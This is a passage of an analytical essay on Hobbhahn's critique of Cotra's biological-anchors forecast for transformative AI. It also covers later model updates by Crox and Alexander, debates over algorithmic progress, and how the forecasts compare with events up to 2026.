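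He expected AI to become dangerous before it became transformative, because doing serious harm takes less capability than remaking the economy. He wrote that he wouldn't be very surprised if the AI systems of 2033 could cause more than $100 billion in economic damage, even though his median for TAI was 2036. Elsewhere in the post he put the danger 5 to 15 years before TAI, "somewhere between 2015 and 2035". Seven years of that range had already passed when he wrote it, and his 2033 example is only three years before his median. So these dates are rough impressions, and he didn't calculate them with the model. The order still matters to anyone using the forecast to plan safety work, since the time available could run out well before the median date.

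### Fixed rates and the width of the forecast

Hobbhahn called Cotra's model overconfident because it fixes the hardware doubling time and, for each anchor, the algorithmic halving time. The model does let the computation needed for TAI vary by many orders of magnitude.

The simple formula shows how much the algorithmic halving time can matter. Suppose the gap is exactly 8.5 orders of magnitude and hardware price-performance doubles every 2.8 years. With an algorithmic halving time of 1.45 years, TAI becomes affordable in 27 years. Halving times from 1 to 2.5 years give a range of 21 to 37 years, which extends six years below that estimate and ten years above it. The range is narrower for smaller gaps. For a gap of two orders of magnitude, the same halving times give about five to nine years.

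Measured rates vary this way. Over 20 years, the fastest hardware trend in *Trends in GPU price-performance* would multiply computation per dollar by about 800, and the slowest by about 110.

Rates can also change, for instance if AI speeds up research. A lasting change affects a forecast for the 2040s, but a good year followed by a bad one hardly does.

Astral Codex Ten agrees with Hobbhahn's criticism and suggests that distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes as each input varies over its plausible range. Such an analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input and left more room for very early dates. Cotra did discuss which inputs mattered most and gave readers tools for changing them.

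But distributions would have helped only if they were wide enough. A narrow spread around Cotra's halving times would have excluded even the rate that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers. The limits on total algorithmic progress also needed wide distributions. In the medium-horizon example, varying the halving time but not the limit would have shown that faster algorithmic progress hardly mattered.

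Hobbhahn's best guess has the same weakness, since it also uses fixed rates. He tried to make up for this in his independent impression, which he described as much more uncertain than the other versions. He found both the arguments for very short timelines and those for much longer ones convincing, and saw no good way to decide between them. He also used the independent impression to allow for unknown unknowns and for disruptions his other versions left out, such as wars and pandemics.

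The model has no input for such things, so Hobbhahn changed the anchor weights until the final distribution looked right to him. He therefore told readers to "mostly ignore" the weights and look at the distribution. For example, the evolution anchor gets 5% in this version and 3% in his best guess, but this doesn't mean he found it more plausible.

This version gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 30%, up from 24% in the best guess, and the long-horizon anchor 13%, down from 17%. Both changes should make the dates earlier, yet the median is five years later. This version also assumes a somewhat larger model, at about 0.6 times the brain's computation, and a hardware doubling time of 3 years. In the medium-horizon calculation, those two changes delay the date when training becomes affordable by only a year or two. The rest of the delay presumably comes from adjustments missing from his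 table of inputs.

The independent impression is also only slightly wider than the best guess. Its 10% and 75% dates are 30 years apart, compared with 27 in the best guess. The 10% date moved later, from about 2025 to about 2028. If Hobbhahn had only become less certain about the rates, it should have moved earlier, because progress might turn out faster than he assumed. The adjustment mainly made the forecast later, so it did little to correct the overconfidence he had criticised.

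## Responses, and how the inputs have held up since

The few early comments on Hobbhahn's post mostly came from people who thought his dates were still too late. Within two hours of the post going up on the EA Forum, Bjartur Tómas wrote that people were too quick to dismiss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Tómas thought this would require a model with some scientific intuition, common sense and an understanding of the code that produced it, and that such a model was no longer far off. Hobbhahn had named this feedback loop among his reasons for faster progress.

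Another commenter argued that the date had already passed, because GPT-3's computation and data would be enough for superhuman AI with the right algorithm. That algorithm would have to learn more from each operation than a person does, since training GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP and a brain performs 10²⁴ in 32 years by Cotra's estimate. It would also have to use over eight orders of magnitude less computation than Hobbhahn's median medium-horizon training run, whereas Cotra allowed for a reduction of three.

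In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest with $225,000 in prizes, a successor to the one Hobbhahn had written for. Manifund, a site where investors could buy a share of an essay's possible winnings, crossposted his essay. Manifund chose the essays itself and posting there didn't count as an entry, so the crosspost doesn't show that he entered. Manifund's *AI Worldviews* account held seven essays, including his, until their writers claimed them.

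### Hobbhahn's review and the evolution anchor

In December 2023 Hobbhahn reviewed the post and stood by most of it, except the hardware argument. He disagreed with Cotra more strongly than before, and even his aggressive version, with its 2032 median, now seemed too conservative to him. His new median was 2030 or earlier, the most recent estimate he has added to the post.

The new date isn't directly comparable with 2036, because it is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, whereas the model's dates are for when training TAI becomes affordable. Hobbhahn wrote that he was "mostly confused about TAI" because he held conflicting beliefs about what powerful AI would do to the economy. He also thought there was a substantial probability that an AI able to automate most current jobs would arrive before 2026. None did, but he didn't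 say how probable he thought it was, so this counts only mildly against him.

Hobbhahn credited much of the change to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had commented on the original post before publication. He thought Kokotajlo's intuitions about timelines had been consistently better than his own, and said that Kokotajlo's arguments had moved him towards earlier dates several times. The review doesn't set out those arguments, and the 2030 date has no equivalent of the table of inputs that let anyone dispute the 2036 date.

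*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), posted on the EA Forum in March 2024, reviews critics of the evolution anchor and finds that most wanted a higher estimate than Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP. Ege Erdil, for example, got 10⁴⁵ by taking all the energy Earth has received from the Sun and converting it to operations at the theoretical minimum energy per operation. He also argued that people can only observe a planet where evolution succeeded in producing them. If it usually fails, the expected computation needed for a success could be up to a million times higher. Another critic, who wanted to simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule, got 10⁶⁰.

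Hobbhahn's criticism is the only one in Ahuja and Schmidt's table that counts against the anchor without rejecting the whole model. Ahuja and Schmidt thought Erdil's conversion overestimated nature's energy efficiency, so they replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy efficiency of a human brain or body. That gave upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure.

The dispute hardly affects Hobbhahn's median. A run of 10⁴¹ FLOP is already infeasible for most of the century, so raising the estimate to 10⁴⁵ changes only the late end of the forecast.

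### Davidson's model with newer growth rates

The growth rates matter much more. In 2025 John Crox published *Takeoff speeds update*, which put newer data into Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's model. Davidson had assumed that the effective compute of the largest training runs (physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Cotra's doubling times imply a similar rate from 2025 on, between 2.3-fold and 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's data showed physical computation growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, which Crox combined into roughly twelvefold. At that rate, effective compute grows as much in one year as it would in 2.7 years at Davidson's rate.

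Crox's other change was to lower the amount of compute needed for full automation. In Davidson's model, going from AI that can automate 1% of tasks to AI that can automate all of them takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and put their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Full automation would then need about 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with Davidson's 10³⁶.

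| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| New estimate of how much AI research is automatable | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then built scenarios in which growth slows, because spending can't keep rising at this pace much beyond 2030 without approaching $1 trillion. Those scenarios run from 2026 to about 2035, with a mean of 2030.

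The 2.5% figure is the weak point, and Crox admitted that it was hard to ground in data. He supported it with interviews of AI researchers and a test by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In that test, the best models scored about as well as human researchers did in four hours. His conservative scenario starts from 1% and assumes that full automation is eight orders of magnitude away, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP. So Crox, like Hobbhahn, got much of his shift by lowering a requirement that nobody has measured.

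### What went wrong with Cotra's date

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, revisited Cotra's report in February 2026 and attributed its late date mainly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. By his account, she expected about 30% a year and the real figure was 200%. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but she left out the length of training runs, which has grown and increased the computation used to train each model. Alexander credited Hobbhahn with criticizing fixed rates and with seeing that algorithms would improve faster, though Hobbhahn had two more years of data.

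Alexander simplifies Crox's result when he writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. The growth rates alone give late 2034. Getting to 2030 also requires the 2.5% estimate, which Alexander leaves out. Without that estimate, the case that one bad input explains the error looks weaker.

He also thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current views. But someone correcting the report in 2020 would also have had to change her limits on total progress. With Cotra's inputs, the simple calculation used earlier for the median medium-horizon run gives 2044. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2025 with no limit, the date moves to about 2035. If her thousandfold limit stays, progress stops after six years and the date is still 2044.

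Hobbhahn's version is less sensitive to this because his smaller model leaves a smaller gap to close. A threefold rate moves the same run from 2036 to about 2032 without a limit, or 2033 with one.

### How fast algorithms have improved

| | Gain per year | Halving time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 2 to 3.5 years | 7 to 32 times |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | 1.5 to 1.7 times | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 75 to 200 times |
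| Hobbhahn, aggressive | 1.7 to 2 times | 1 to 1.3 years | 200 to 1,000 times |
| Epoch AI's estimate | about 3 times | about 7.6 months | about 59,000 times |

Hobbhahn moved in the right direction, but not very far. Measured in halvings per year, his best guess is about a quarter of the way from the middle of Cotra's range to Epoch AI's estimate, and even the fast end of his aggressive version is well below Epoch's.

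Alexander explains the gap by arguing that measured progress depends on how difficult the task is. Matching AlexNet, the target in Cotra's main source, was easy by 2019. Researchers had already found most of the simple improvements for that task, but harder tasks leave more room for progress.

According to *Takeoff speeds update*, Epoch AI based the threefold figure on few data points, combined different evaluations and couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) identifies a more basic problem, that most of the gains depend on scale. It attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of computation) to two changes, the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and the Chinchilla rule for dividing computation between a bigger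 model and more data. Both help large training runs much more than small ones.

Cotra and Hobbhahn treat algorithms and physical computation as separate terms, each with its own growth rate. If better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, a drop in spending would slow growth in both. Also, transformers date from 2017, so Cotra's estimates of what TAI would need with 2020 algorithms already assume them. The gain from adopting transformers shouldn't be counted again as progress since 2020. Hobbhahn's range may therefore be less of an underestimate than the table suggests.

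Scale-dependence could also shorten timelines. A training run large enough for TAI would be far bigger than anything in the data, and some improvements might save more computation at that scale than they do now. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that the measured rate depends strongly on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Threefold a year is a reasonable estimate of the progress leading developers made while their computation was growing four- or fivefold a year, but it is a less reliable guide to the 2030s.

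### Does the model only return what its user puts in?

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had attacked Cotra's method since its early days, asked readers to challenge his account of how Open Philanthropy came to its views on AI. He held that badly founded timelines had controlled the foundation's funding (Yudkowsky 2025, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*). In the discussion, Kokotajlo recalled that he had once changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. Another participant asked why, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that they started from intuition and then looked for inputs to match.

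The objection also applies to Hobbhahn, even if he settled his disagreements before he saw the dates. Like anyone who understands the forecast, he already knew that a smaller model or faster algorithms would mean earlier dates.

Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions, rather than his intuitions shaping the model. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said he valued the model partly because it helped him state and refine his own. His answer is candid, but it relies on his memory of his own thinking.

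A better reply is that the model splits one big guess into smaller ones that other people can check. Cotra's figures for spending, hardware and algorithms were all specific enough to correct with later data, and Crox and Alexander could find the error because she had written the inputs down, which they couldn't have done with a bare guess of 2050. This reply doesn't apply to the computation that TAI requires, because nobody can measure that until someone builds TAI. Most of Hobbhahn's shift comes from his smaller model, which is a guess about that computation.

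In a related argument among readers of Alexander's article, one suspected that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable-sounding date. The reply was that she had little freedom, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. But her 2022 revision moved her median about a decade earlier without relying on faster algorithms, so she clearly had room for judgement elsewhere in the forecast.

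Kokotajlo's group has since dropped the brain comparison. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that forecasts based on the brain's computation have "a surprisingly good track record", and mentions that in about 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg were already predicting AGI in the late 2020s. But it sets its own requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that AI systems can complete. The forecaster still has to guess what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, though that guess is about something closer to the work in question than synapse counts are.

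### The dates against events up to 2026

Cotra's spending forecast has done well. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, and Epoch AI put the cost of training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that year, at about $400 million. A comment in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* compares her figure with those of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), who in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050.

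Hobbhahn's "transformer TAI hypothesis", that one more order of magnitude of scale and some engineering might be enough for transformative AI, has held up badly. GPT-4 took roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 12 times as much as PaLM, and it did not transform the economy. The hypothesis could still be right only if the missing engineering turns out to be very large, and Hobbhahn didn't describe it that way.

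Recent systems also cast some doubt on his short-horizon anchor. With his smaller model, the anchor's median training requirement is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Crox puts the best systems of late 2024 at 10²⁷ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which is equivalent to about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms if efficiency tripled each year. If growth stayed close to the measured rates, developers passed Hobbhahn's median in 2025. The doubt is greater for the aggressive version, which requires even less computation and gives this anchor more weight.

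This test is rough because Crox estimated the size of some models from their prices, the threefold rate is in dispute, and Hobbhahn allowed up to four years between an affordable training run and its economic effects. If TAI has not arrived by 2029, that delay will no longer explain its absence.

Alexander goes further and calls the shortest horizon "ruled out", because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching day-long tasks by early 2026. He confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's horizon length. METR measures the length of tasks that a finished system can complete, whereas Cotra's term is about feedback during training, so a model trained on short horizons might still carry out long tasks.

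On AI research, the evidence from 2026 mostly favours early dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update counts coding as automated once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that by early March its author's January forecast of METR's time horizon for the year already looked too conservative.

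These sources have similar outlooks, and forecasters who expect AGI soon may be quick to see confirmation. But practitioners changed their views too. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and had completely reversed his view two months later.

The evidence from paid work was more mixed. 80,000 Hours also counted AI's struggles to run a business among its evidence, but customers were paying for rapidly growing amounts of AI output. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, close to the median of Hobbhahn's aggressive version. Its authors give the extrapolation some weight but point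 out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

AI must do much more than earn good revenue to count as TAI. By Cotra's definition, it would have to raise world economic growth from 2% or 3% a year to 20% or 30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. AI that automates most programming could arrive well before that, which is why Hobbhahn could be confident enough to name a date for AGI and still be unsure about TAI.
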